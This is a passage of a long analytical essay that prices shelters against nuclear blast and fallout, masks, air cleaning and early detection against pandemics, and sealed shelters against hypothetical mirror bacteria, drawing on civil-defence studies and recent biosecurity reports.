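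Cheaper launches alone made the budget office's 2025 estimates 30 to 40 percent lower than its earlier ones for the same constellations. But most of the satellites would still be in the wrong place to intercept a missile at any given moment.

Judging a defence only by its interception rate can also undervalue it if it disrupts the attacker's plan. The January study assumed that the Soviet Union would plan well and avoid defended cities until late in the attack. If Soviet planners instead insisted on hitting the richest cities first, $15.1 billion of defence, including shelters, could save up to 35 percent of American industry, 28 percentage points more than against a well-planned attack. An attacker unsure how well a defence works may also decide not to attack, though nobody can reliably price that deterrent effect.

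### Whether defence leads to larger arsenals

McNamara's main objection to defending cities was that the Soviet Union would respond. He compared two versions of a city defence that used short-range interceptors. The lighter one would cover 25 cities and cost at least $10.5 billion, and the heavier one would cover 50 and cost at least $20 billion. Both totals include some improvements to shelters and bomber defences. If the Soviet Union did not react, the lighter defence would reduce deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 15 million, and the heavier one would reduce them to 10 million. But deaths would rise to 90 million if the Soviet Union added 200 mobile missiles against the lighter defence, and to 75 million if it added 650 against the heavier one.

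The United States was already behaving as he predicted. It had spent $1.2 billion on ways to get its missiles past Soviet defences. It was also speeding up work on a new submarine missile and preparing to put three warheads on each new Minuteman, partly in case the Soviet Union deployed a full defence.

Part of the reply also comes from McNamara's own figures. They show the heavier defence still saving 25 million people after the Soviet response, although he said that response would leave American losses no lower "in any meaningful sense". At $20 billion, the defence would cost $800 for each life saved if war came. He expected the final cost to be up to twice as high, but $1,600 per life would still be cheap. If the chance of war were 1 in 100, that higher figure would become $160,000 per expected life saved.

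However, that calculation depends on the interceptors working about as well as their designers hoped. If they failed, the United States would face 650 more missiles that the Soviet Union might not otherwise have built.

The cost of the Soviet response also depended on how many Americans the Soviet Union thought it must be able to kill to deter an attack. To offset each dollar of American spending, it would have to spend $0.25 if the number was 22 million, $1 if it was 44 million and $1.67 if it was 66 million. An opponent has little reason to respond to a defence that leaves its threat largely intact. An enclave of a few thousand people is therefore unlikely to start an arms race, unless they are the leaders and commanders whom the opponent most wants to threaten.

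## Pricing shelter from blast and fallout

An enclave that cannot afford interceptors can still try to survive a missile attack by sheltering. What the shelter must withstand depends on how far away the missiles explode.

Near the explosion, the main danger is overpressure, the amount by which the blast wave raises air pressure above normal. Engineers measure it in pounds per square inch (psi), and normal air pressure is 14.7 psi. *Civil Defense Shelters* (Chester and Zimmerman, 1986), a review of decades of American research for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that a 5 psi blast wave brings a wind of 160 miles an hour and that ordinary commercial buildings turn to rubble above 10 to 12 psi. Even if a shelter's walls hold, air bursting through an open door or vent can kill the people inside, so a blast shelter needs strong doors and valves that shut its air intakes.

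Above about 30 psi, the radiation a weapon emits in its first minute also matters, especially from smaller warheads. It can require a thicker roof than the blast does. Above 75 psi, the ground can jolt hard enough to break the legs of someone standing on a concrete floor.

Heat travels further than destructive blast. A one-megaton explosion at ground level can start fires four or five miles away, where the overpressure is only 2 to 3 psi. Earth and concrete block the flash, but a building burning above a basement shelter can overheat the shelter, use up its oxygen and fill it with carbon monoxide. The shelter therefore needs an air intake well away from buildings and an escape tunnel in case rubble blocks the door.

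Fallout can kill people far beyond the reach of blast and fire. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which collects radioactive material and falls back to earth downwind, mostly within 24 hours. In one hypothetical 6,559-megaton attack on the United States, more than 80 percent of the population would risk a lethal dose without shelter.

### Two weeks behind thick walls

Fallout radiation weakens quickly, falling to about a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven (the seven-ten rule). If the level outdoors is 1,000 roentgens (R) per hour one hour after the explosion, it is about 100 R per hour after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. A total of about 450 R over a short period kills half the people exposed.

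The rule corresponds to a formula for the total dose:

D = 5 × R₁ × (t₁^−0.2 − t₂^−0.2)

R₁ is the radiation level in R per hour one hour after the explosion, and t₁ and t₂ are the hours at which exposure starts and ends. Suppose R₁ is 1,000 R per hour and the fallout arrives after one hour. Somebody who stays outdoors until the end of the second week receives about 3,400 R. In a building that cuts radiation to a fortieth of the outdoor level, the dose is 86 R, which most people would survive. A trench with a thick earth roof can cut radiation to a two-hundredth of the outdoor level, which reduces the dose to 17 R. A concrete box under two or three feet of earth can bring the dose below 4 R.

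About 84 percent of the outdoor dose arrives in the first three days. But a person who left the shelter after three days and lived outdoors would still receive about 560 R by the end of the second week, enough to kill most people. After two weeks, eight hours outside would add about 7 R. Living outdoors for another two weeks would add 200 R, so people in the worst areas would still have to sleep under cover or move away.

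Two weeks in a crowded shelter is hard to endure. In trials by the University of Georgia in the 1960s, about 10 percent of 3,510 paid volunteers left early, some because of the heat. A shelter for more than a few people needs a fan, and either power or somebody to crank it.

Thick walls and a long stay in shelter do not protect people from a direct hit. By the early 1960s, American researchers had accepted that protecting civilians from a very close explosion was not worth the cost.

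### What a place costs

Every row of the table except the last comes from Chester and Zimmerman, who used 1985 dollars, each worth roughly three of today's. The last row is the amount the Swiss government set in 2025, converted at about $1.25 to the franc.

| Shelter | Price per place then | Price per place today |
|---|---|---|
| Covered trench, dug in a crisis | $1–20 | $3–60 |
| Fallout shelter in a new masonry building | $50 | $150 |
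| Basement of a new building, 30 psi | $335 | $1,000 |
| Basement of a new building, 50 psi | $500 | $1,500 |
| Separate small blast shelter | $500–2,500 | $1,500–7,500 |
| Tunnels under a city | $2,000–5,000 | $6,000–15,000 |
| Swiss basement shelter, 1980s | $350–500 | $1,050–1,500 |
| Swiss shelter, 2026 | 1,400 francs | $1,750 |

The basement prices are averages from design studies, and cover only the extra cost of strengthening a basement the owner was going to build anyway. Real bids were higher. When the American government added a 15 psi shelter to a new hospital in Washington, two contractors bid the equivalent of $383 and $617 per place, allowing ten square feet per person. A scale model survived 50 psi with only hairline cracks, so the design was stronger than it needed to be.

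Chester and Zimmerman thought the United States needed 160 million places in blast shelters and 80 million in fallout shelters. Their typical prices for shelters built into new buildings were $300 per blast place and $50 per fallout place. The total would be $52 billion, or about $156 billion today, which is roughly an eighth of the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for Golden Dome. However, the country would have to wait years for enough new buildings.

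Switzerland has about 370,000 shelters, with a place for nearly every resident, according to Newser's *Switzerland Decides It's Time to Upgrade Civilian Bunkers*. Chester and Zimmerman describe standard Swiss designs that resist blast pressures of 15 or 44 psi, with thicker walls where a burning basement might heat them. At the distance where the blast from a 100-kiloton warhead reaches 44 psi, the stronger design's roof is too thin to stop the radiation from the first minute after the explosion.

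Many of these shelters are ageing. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Mise en œuvre du concept concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025) reports that some are more than 40 years old and need new ventilators and gas filters. On 22 October 2025 the government approved new rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. Owners must now pay 1,400 francs for each required shelter place they do not build. Extensions and conversions count as new buildings, and public shelters that lack beds and dry toilets must get them.

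The government also approved extra money to renovate command posts and civil-protection facilities. The renovation will cost about 220 million francs over 15 years from 2027. Shelters for residents are funded separately. The Swiss Times' *Federal Council wants to modernize ageing shelters due to wars* puts the payments available to the cantons at about 880 million francs. At 1,400 francs per place, that would buy about 630,000 new places for a population of about nine million.

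Finland has required shelters under apartment blocks and offices since the 1950s, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023). They can hold 4.8 million of the country's 5.5 million people, according to UNN's *Will accommodate 4.8 million people and protect against a nuclear strike*, but their prices are harder to find. SFS's *Civil defence shelters must be up to par during crisis* (2022) explains that the shelters protect against blast, fragments, collapsing buildings, gas and fallout. Owners may use them for storage or hobbies as long as they can clear them within 72 hours, though a surprise attack would come sooner than that. The Finnish interior ministry found that more than 90 percent of the shelters would protect people well against conventional weapons, according to IEU Monitoring (2023), but this is weak evidence of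 how they would perform close to a nuclear explosion.

Sweden has about 64,000 shelters for seven million people. In *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, the country's civil defence agency, MCF, tells people to expect to be able to stay for at least three days and to bring their own food. Three days would be too short for fallout as heavy as in the example above.

### How hardening changes the attack

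A stronger shelter has to be closer to an explosion before it fails, so each weapon destroys fewer of them. For an explosion at ground level, a standard approximation is:

P = 93.5 × W/r³ + 32.3 × √(W/r³)

P is the overpressure in psi, W is the weapon's yield in megatons and r is the distance in kilometres. The next table applies the formula to one-megaton weapons and a city of 300 square kilometres. It assumes that everyone inside the lethal radius dies and everyone outside survives. It also ignores overlap between the circles; accounting for it would raise every count by at least a fifth.

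The prices are in 1964 dollars and come from a formula in *The Design and Performance of "Optimum" Blast Shelter Programs* (Brown, 1964). The formula puts the cost of a shelter place at $50 plus $20 times the square root of the overpressure it can withstand. An earlier version of the paper was part of Project Harbor, a study of civil defence by about 60 scientists and engineers for the National Academy of Sciences.

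| Overpressure withstood | Lethal radius | Weapons to cover the city | Price per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 psi (ordinary houses) | 4.2 km | 5 | – |
| 10 psi | 3.0 km | 11 | $113 |
| 30 psi | 1.8 km | 30 | $160 |
| 100 psi | 1.1 km | 80 | $250 |
| 1,000 psi | 0.5 km | 430 | $680 |

If a million people live in the city, 100 psi shelters for all of them cost $250 million. The attacker then needs about 75 more weapons to kill everyone. Those weapons cost $1.9 billion at $25 million each, the price that Glenn Kent's team gave for a reliable Soviet missile in the same year. The defender therefore spends about 13 cents for each extra dollar of attack, a ratio of 0.13, whereas the team's ratios for interceptors ran from 3.2 to 20.

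As with interceptors, the cost would rise if 30 such cities had to be protected. It would reach $7.5 billion, and the ratio for the city that is attacked would rise to about 4. But shelters also help when the attacker can't cover the whole city. Each weapon kills about 12,500 people in 100 psi shelters, compared with about 186,000 in ordinary houses.

Raising a shelter's strength from 10 to 100 psi multiplies the number of weapons an attacker needs by about seven, but going from 100 to 1,000 psi multiplies that number by only about five. Prices above 100 psi are also very uncertain. Chester and Zimmerman found that below 100 psi the cost of a buried shelter depends little on its strength, so there is little reason to build a weak one.

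The attacker can respond by dividing its explosive power among several small warheads. Together they cover more ground than one large warhead of the same total power, because doubling the lethal radius takes eight times the power. The Canada Emergency Measures Organization's *EMO National Digest* (1969) reprinted part of the Little Harbor report, a 1967 update of Project Harbor. The reprint cites an American example in which replacing one large warhead with several small ones cut total power to a twentieth, but cut the area under a given overpressure only to 29 percent. Those figures fit ten 50-kiloton warheads in place of one of 10 megatons. Shelters far from any target would benefit from the change because there would be much less fallout.

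Accuracy matters more when the attacker wants to destroy one particular shelter. If half of all weapons land within a distance m of the aim point, the chance that one weapon destroys a shelter with lethal radius r is 1 − 0.5^((r/m)²). If m is two kilometres, an attacker using one-megaton weapons needs 12 of them for a 90 percent chance of destroying a 100 psi shelter and 61 for a 1,000 psi shelter. If m is 200 metres, one weapon is enough for either.

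Digging deeper puts more earth between the shelter and the explosion, but a weapon that burrows a few metres into the ground before exploding sends far more of its energy downwards. It can shake a buried structure as hard as a weapon more than ten times as powerful exploding at the surface.

### Whether civil defence saves lives

Opponents of civil defence have long argued that shelters would become ovens in a burning city. They point to the bombing of Hamburg in 1943, which killed more than 40,000 people, many of them in the basements of tall buildings. Chester and Zimmerman reply that 85 percent of the people in the burned-out area survived and that nobody died inside the purpose-built bunkers. Hamburg is much stronger evidence for good bunkers than for basements, but even by 1944 bunkers had room for only about 15 percent of the population of the German cities considered likely targets.

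The best evidence for the charge of false confidence comes from the American programme. By the mid-1980s, the government had identified 245 million places in existing buildings that would cut fallout radiation to a fortieth or less, nominally enough for everybody. But most were in areas that an attacker would probably hit, many were on upper floors, and Chester and Zimmerman concede that people could probably not survive in the vast majority if fire swept the area. The Department of Defense (1963) also assumed that 10 percent of the population would not take shelter at all and that many others would arrive late or leave the shielded parts too soon.

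Supporters rely mostly on calculations. A Pentagon study in 1978 estimated that 100 psi shelters in the areas at risk, with fallout shelters elsewhere, would save close to 90 percent of Americans even with little warning. The Little Harbor group thought civil defence would save at least as many lives per dollar as the missile defences of the time, particularly when budgets were small. These results depend on the size of the attack. Brown aimed to keep blast deaths to 20 percent in a 3,000-megaton attack on cities, and accepted that an attack ten times larger would completely overwhelm the shelters.

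Some critics also fear that leaders who think their people are safe will take more risks, or that an opponent will build more missiles. These are serious objections to a shelter programme in a nuclear superpower, but they apply much less to a country that threatens nobody, as the Canadian government's scientific adviser on civil defence argued when he introduced the Little Harbor report.

The argument for shelters is strongest for fallout, because it relies on measured radioactive decay and simple shielding. The argument that shelters would keep people alive inside a bombed city depends on far more assumptions.

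### An enclave near a target, and an enclave that is the target

Suppose 500 people live five kilometres from an air base, and an attacker explodes a one-megaton weapon on the base. The overpressure at the enclave is less than 4 psi. If the weapon lands three kilometres off course in their direction, the overpressure is about 23 psi, so a 50 psi shelter leaves a good margin. The shelter would cost about $750,000 at today's prices in the basement of a new building. If the wind is blowing towards them, fallout is the greater danger, and they need a thick roof, filtered air and supplies for well over two weeks. The attacker has no reason to fire another missile at them, so this enclave can be protected cheaply.

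One accurate missile will kill those 500 people if an attacker targets them, however much concrete they can afford. The shelter fails even though the missile, at the 1964 price, costs about $250 million in today's money, hundreds of times as much as the shelter.

Dividing the group among several shelters would protect it more than thickening the walls. Ten 100 psi shelters, each more than 2.2 kilometres from the next, would force the attacker to use ten one-megaton weapons instead of one. Even at $7,500 a place, the shelters would cost less than $4 million in total. But a single missile can carry ten smaller warheads, and an accurate 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a 100 psi shelter about 99 percent of the time. The group would therefore have to hide its shelters as well as separate them, or build more shelters than the attacker has warheads to spare.

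## Pricing protection from a contagious pathogen

An enclave needs protection from epidemics even if no attacker knows it exists, because people can carry a contagious pathogen there from elsewhere. In a missile war, by contrast, a shelter far from any target can survive because nobody aims at it.

### Why many people think biology favours the attacker

A pathogen copies itself in the people it infects, at no further cost to whoever released it, while the defender has to develop a vaccine, manufacture every dose and deliver it. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a defence like this costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the attack. By comparison,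 even interceptors in orbit came to only about 175 times the price of a missile.

Vaccines also take time. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study for the RAND Corporation, estimated how long the United States would have in a near-worst case. They used a simple formula:

t = T × log₂(final infections / initial infections)

T is the number of days infections take to double, and t is the number of days an outbreak takes to reach a given size. The strict lockdown scenario uses a T of 3.43 days, an estimate from China's Hubei province in early 2020. Starting from one infection among 16 million essential workers, half of them would have caught the disease by day 79. With no restrictions and a T of 1.6 days, half of all Americans would have caught it by day 44.

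The American government aims to develop a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a threat and to have enough for everyone 30 days later. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year. The formula overstates the speed of an outbreak in its later stages, when fewer people are left to infect, but a vaccine would probably still come too late.

### The case for barriers

Snyder-Beattie accepts that the attacker spends less, but denies that defence is hopeless. His plan, published in October 2025, relies on the fact that every pathogen must enter a body to do harm. A barrier that keeps particles out works even if nobody has identified the pathogen, whereas most vaccines and drugs work against only one or a few pathogens.

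Snyder-Beattie illustrates this with people in boxes. If an attacker can release something directly into a box with one person inside, the defender probably cannot save that person. But if ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects one person, the defender can wall off the other nine. He thinks real populations are more like the connected boxes, because people are spread out and it is hard to deliver anything physical to all of them.

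*The Four Pillars* lists four kinds of defence: personal protective equipment, "biohardening" (barriers and sterilisation that make buildings safe), early-warning systems that can detect any pathogen, and medical countermeasures. Snyder-Beattie expects that ending a catastrophe would take drugs or vaccines. The other defences would keep essential services running until those arrived.

Masks are the most urgent equipment because the lungs are the hardest part of the body to protect. People can sterilise water and surfaces, but they cannot stop breathing for more than a few minutes. The lungs also have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes, which people can cover with improvised goggles or visors.

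Barriers also improve the cost-exchange ratio. A defender who has stockpiled smallpox vaccine would have to buy another vaccine against an unrelated disease, but the same masks would work against both if the diseases spread through the air. Until the masks or filters wear out, protection against another attack costs almost nothing extra. Masks still fail the test of being cheaper than the attack, because the initial stockpile costs far more, but they can be affordable and worth much more than they cost.

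### What each kind of mask costs

A protection factor is the concentration of particles outside a mask divided by the concentration inside, so a mask with a factor of 100 lets in one particle in 100. The table gives the plan's estimates. The last column assumes six months of use.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price each | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
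| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable half-mask respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

A reusable half-mask has a flexible rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. It costs about as much per day as an N95 and protects roughly ten times as well. A powered respirator, which uses a fan to supply filtered air, protects better still but costs about 30 times as much to buy.

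The plan's main example is a stockpile of 40 million half-masks at $50 each, which would cost $2 billion. That is about a six-hundredth of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome. The same number of powered respirators would cost $24 billion to $100 billion, and sealed suits $80 billion to $400 billion.

Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could make a half-mask for $10, partly by using food-grade silicone and one filter instead of two. At that price, 40 million would cost $400 million. Patel and colleagues assume $25 per mask for a large order spread over several years, and $50 if the government wants them all within a year and factories have to expand quickly.

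Estimates of shelf life differ too. Snyder-Beattie says 20 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives 10 years for many facepieces and five for most filters, while Patel and colleagues give five to ten years for facepieces and two to five for filters. If the facepieces last ten years, the $2 billion stockpile costs $200 million a year, plus the cost of replacing the filters one to four times over the decade. A set of filters lasts about six months in use. If a vaccine took as long as the first COVID-19 vaccines did, every worker would need a second set, which factories might not be able to supply during a pandemic.

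### Who needs a mask

Most people could stay at home during a lethal pandemic, as long as others kept the power and water running and delivered food. The number of workers who have to go out therefore determines the smallest useful stockpile. The plan cites estimates of 12 million to 45 million for the United States. Patel and colleagues use 16 million, based on a government advisory council's 2007 count, and the Federation of American Scientists uses about 50 million. At $50 a mask, the cost ranges from $600 million for 12 million workers to $2.5 billion for 50 million.

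A low estimate could be dangerous because essential industries depend on one another. Farms need fertiliser, fertiliser plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need pipelines and vehicles. Leaving one group of workers off the list could stop the others from doing their jobs.

Patel and colleagues aimed to keep at least half of essential workers free of infection until a vaccine arrived, a threshold they call arbitrary. They also assumed that nobody would stay at home out of fear or to look after relatives. But an American government plan projects absence rates of up to 40 percent in an extreme pandemic, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 40 percent stayed away and the country needed half its essential workers, it could not lose more than one in six of those still willing to come in.

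In 2022 the American national stockpile held about 540 million N95 masks, which would have given 50 million workers one a day for less than 11 days. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) also cites an analysis that found N95s would not protect indoor workers well enough in such a pandemic. An equivalent supply of half-masks would take up about 1.5 percent of the warehouse space needed for N95s.

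A small enclave can give everyone a mask, so it doesn't have to decide who is essential. Half-masks at $50 each would cost $100,000 for a town of 2,000, compared with about $1,750 per person for a place in a Swiss shelter. But if the town gets its power or food from outside, it also depends on workers it doesn't employ having masks.

### When both people wear a mask

If an infected person wears a mask with a protection factor of 100, about one particle in 100 escapes into the room. If another person in the room wears the same kind of mask, about one in 100 of those particles gets through. Together the masks cut transmission 10,000-fold. This works only if the masks filter exhaled air, and many half-masks have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered.

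Snyder-Beattie believes a 10,000-fold reduction would stop even measles, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can breathe out. Patel and colleagues set a stricter requirement for a deliberately severe case:

P_in × P_out × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

P_in is the protection factor for air entering the healthy person's mask, and P_out is the factor for air leaving the infected person's. The last term, λ, is the room's air-cleaning rate in equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change removes about 63 percent of airborne pathogens, and three remove 95 percent.

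Patel and colleagues assume half-masks that cut the pathogen in both exhaled and inhaled air by a factor of 200. Together these lower exposure by a factor of 40,000, and the room needs 2.5 air changes an hour. With a factor of 100 in each direction, it needs ten. If the masks had valves that released breath unfiltered, the room would need 500 even with a factor of 200 for inhaled air, far more than an ordinary building could provide.

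### Cleaning the air in ordinary buildings

Of the ways to clean air, filtration is the easiest to price. Patel and colleagues assume that each of the 16 million workers has 100 square metres of floor space under a three-metre ceiling. Cleaning all that air 2.5 times an hour means filtering 12 billion cubic metres an hour. In a 2022 test by Rachael Dal Porto and colleagues, a home-made unit built from a box fan delivered about 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The country would need 10 million of these, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total.

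With masks that have a protection factor of 100, it would need four times as many filter units, at $2 billion to $4 billion. The additional units would cost more than the 16 million masks, so buying masks that fit well would save money. With well-fitting masks and the same floor space per person, a workshop for 20 people would need 13 units, costing $650 to $1,300.

Glycol vapour, the main ingredient of theatrical fog, is another option. Snyder-Beattie says it cut airborne microbes about 10,000-fold in trials in military barracks in the 1940s, which he regards as close to the best possible. In an ordinary building, moving air carries the vapour away, so he expects a reduction of about 30-fold. For a room with one air change an hour, that would be equivalent to having 30, more than enough for masks of factor 100 to meet the requirement of Patel and colleagues. Natural-gas companies already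 use so much of one glycol that the American supply could treat all industrial floor space and some homes. Snyder-Beattie considers the vapour very safe to breathe but wants more studies of long-term exposure.

Far-ultraviolet light can also disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Snyder-Beattie wants more trials and doubts that enough lamps could be installed everywhere within two years.

All these air-treatment results measure the air, not whether people avoided infection. Patel and colleagues propose a trial at isolated military bases to fill that gap. Some bases would use masks, air cleaning and strict rules, and researchers would compare their rates of influenza and other common infections with those at unprotected bases. The defences would need redesigning if the protected bases had outbreaks too, but an absence of outbreaks wouldn't prove that they could stop a more contagious pathogen.

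Fans and lamps also need electricity. Snyder-Beattie admits that his plan would not work well if a nuclear attack destroyed infrastructure at the same time. Half-masks would still work without power, and so would a towel soaked in glycol, though less reliably.

### How well people wear masks

The factor of 200 comes from a 2015 laboratory study by Xinjian He and colleagues, in which volunteers wore half-masks while simulating work tasks. American regulators give the same type of mask a factor of only 10, because their figure approximates the protection that the worst-protected 5 percent of wearers get at work.

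Those wearers can account for much of the risk. Suppose 95 workers in a group of 100 have a protection factor of 200 and the other five have a factor of 10. The five breathe in slightly more particles than the other 95 combined, and the group's average protection factor falls to about 100.

Taking a mask off even briefly also reduces its protection. A worker whose mask has a protection factor of 100 inhales twice as many particles if they remove it for 1 percent of an eight-hour shift, or about five minutes, as they would if they kept it on. A powered respirator with a factor of 10,000, removed for the same time, would protect the worker only about 100-fold. A less protective mask that people can tolerate all day may therefore be safer than a better one that they keep removing.

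Shared breaks are a common-cause failure. If two workers whose masks each have a protection factor of 100 take them off to eat together for those five minutes, their joint protection falls from 10,000-fold to about 100-fold. If they stay in the same room but take their masks off at different times, their joint protection is still about 3,400-fold. Staggering meals costs nothing and would help more than most improvements to the masks.

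Snyder-Beattie says the half-mask he demonstrated fits about 90 percent of faces at the first attempt, although beards are a problem. He also says condensation builds up inside and health workers find it harder to talk through than an N95. The Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which workers preferred reusable masks in risky settings. Snyder-Beattie still wants to test how well the masks seal after ten hours, and he had not yet worn one for a full working week.

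CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* advises employers to know which mask models their workers have been fitted for before buying more. A country that hands out masks in an emergency would have to fit them afterwards, and Patel and colleagues recommend buying enough equipment to check the fit for 16 million people in a week.

Workers also need somewhere safe to eat and sleep. Patel and colleagues assume they eat and sleep outdoors or at home, which works only if nobody in the household is infected. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* recommends preparing safe housing at workplaces, and Snyder-Beattie suggests that power-station staff could live at the plant. If the pathogen persisted in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might, people would also need sealed rooms.

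### Getting a warning in time

Stockpiled masks help only once people know they need them. Doctors usually notice a new disease when patients arrive with unusual symptoms, but HIV spread for decades before doctors identified it. To catch a disease like that sooner, the plan relies on metagenomic sequencing. This involves reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, and looking for anything unfamiliar that keeps appearing.

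The plan's target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, this means raising the alarm when about 0.1 percent of the population has been infected. The table shows how much time different thresholds would give.

| Share infected when the alarm is raised | Days until half are infected, doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 1.6 days |
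|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27 | 14 |
| 1% | 17 | 9 |
| 2.4% | 13 | 7 |

Patel and colleagues chose 2.4 percent because it leaves a week to distribute equipment in their fastest case. Snyder-Beattie expected an American project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, to reach about 1 percent by the end of 2025, which he called "not very good". Detecting an outbreak when it is a tenth the size takes roughly ten times as much sequencing but gains only five to ten days.

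The observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, has expanded since then. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the observatory's network collected from 27 sites over two years. In March 2026 SecureBio reported that the network had published 1.3 trillion reads, each a short stretch of genetic sequence. Patel and colleagues recommend 145 billion reads every day from aircraft wastewater at ten airports, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. At that rate, nine days of sequencing would match the network's published total.

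Even so, sequencing can be very sensitive. *Detection of a single measles infection* (2026) describes a test of city sewage that appeared to pick up one case among more than a million people. But a new pathogen would be harder to recognise, because scientists already know the measles sequence. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, notes that success can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the virus than on whose waste is in the sample.

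An unfamiliar sequence also doesn't show how dangerous a disease is. Governments would have to investigate and then decide whether to close workplaces, possibly before anyone had become seriously ill.

An enclave needs an even earlier warning. Suppose its 2,000 residents mix with outsiders as much as everyone else does until the alarm. When 0.1 percent of the population has been infected, an average of two residents would have caught the disease, and the chance that none had would be only 14 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of closing its doors with nobody infected inside, the enclave would need the alarm when about one person in 19,000 had been infected. If infections double every three days, that is 13 days before the plan's 0.1 percent target. These figures treat infections as independent, but real infections cluster, which improves the odds somewhat. With a later alarm, residents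 would have to isolate from one another after closing the doors, and for a disease with late symptoms that could take a long time.

### Progress by late 2026

The plan's target for the United States is a stockpile of 30 million half-masks by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million. That allows less than $17 per mask, so the plan depends on manufacturers cutting their prices. In 2026 ProEquip, an organisation funded by Snyder-Beattie's programme, was still working towards a stockpile for American essential workers. His colleagues were looking for people to start similar projects in other countries and to write a tested guide to protecting buildings.

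The Federation of American Scientists had named one of the new masks, the ElastoMaskPro, as an example of a half-mask that filters air in both directions. In March 2026 the manufacturer gave up one of the mask's American safety approvals, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026). Masks with that approval number may no longer be sold or used as approved equipment. A stockpile with several designs would be less exposed to a problem with any one of them.

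Detection has more support from other analysts than mask stockpiles do. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026, recommends a national monitoring system with legal deadlines for detecting threats. A dedicated fund would pay for it and release extra money automatically in an emergency. Friedrichs's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* also lists better monitoring among the priorities of a bipartisan working group.

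The Belfer Center recommends investing in the capacity to supply protective equipment rapidly, together with tests, drugs and prototype vaccines. It also wants a reserve of private companies the government could call on for research and manufacturing. These recommendations emphasise medicine and production much more than Snyder-Beattie does. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* agrees with him, arguing that the American programme has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines for particular diseases, and that masks and air treatment could be far more cost-effective.

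The main reason to buy masks in advance is that an epidemic can grow quickly. If infections double every 3.43 days, they will grow about 430-fold during a month's wait for factories to increase production, and the factories may be short of workers by then. The main obstacle is the budget. Funding for the national stockpile is less than $1 billion a year, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, so 40 million masks at $50 each would use up more than two years of it. At $10 each, they would take about five months' funding.

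## Pricing a sealed shelter when the outside is contaminated

Masks and clean rooms can be enough against a disease that spreads from person to person. A microbe that lived in soil, dust and water would make the outdoors dangerous even after the last patient had recovered. Fallout weakens within days, but such a microbe could keep multiplying for years.

The main example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium or fail to kill it. The predators that limit natural bacteria might fail to control mirror bacteria for the same reason.

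If a single bacterium could infect one resident and then spread to the rest, its arrival would be a destroying attack on the shelter, so the defence has to keep out every microbe for as long as people live inside.

### What scientists have concluded since 2024

BBC Science Focus reports that scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992. The warning that drew wide attention was a December 2024 article in *Science*. Its 38 authors, listed in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, include the genome scientist Craig Venter and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), summarise their two main concerns. Mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and cause disease, and they might invade ecosystems after an accidental or deliberate release.

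According to National Academies slides, the longer technical analysis behind the article concluded that countermeasures against mirror bacteria are feasible but would probably not prevent widespread harm, so nobody should create the bacteria given current understanding. The scientists still supported research on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful medicines.

The position on mirror life has since hardened. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a statement from a 2025 conference at Asilomar that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, although major scientific bodies had not adopted one. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* says that governments had not yet set out policies.

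Experts think mirror life could become possible within the next few decades, according to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that prevention has to come first, because containment and defence might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. It treats countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies". A shelter is one of those contingencies, and its designer agrees that most effort should go into prevention.

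### Why the design calls for 14 logs

Horn's *Last Line of Defense* describes a plastic bubble with filtered air, held at a higher pressure than its surroundings. Horn has started a company to sell it, so his prices need checking, but he publishes enough of his working for readers to check them.

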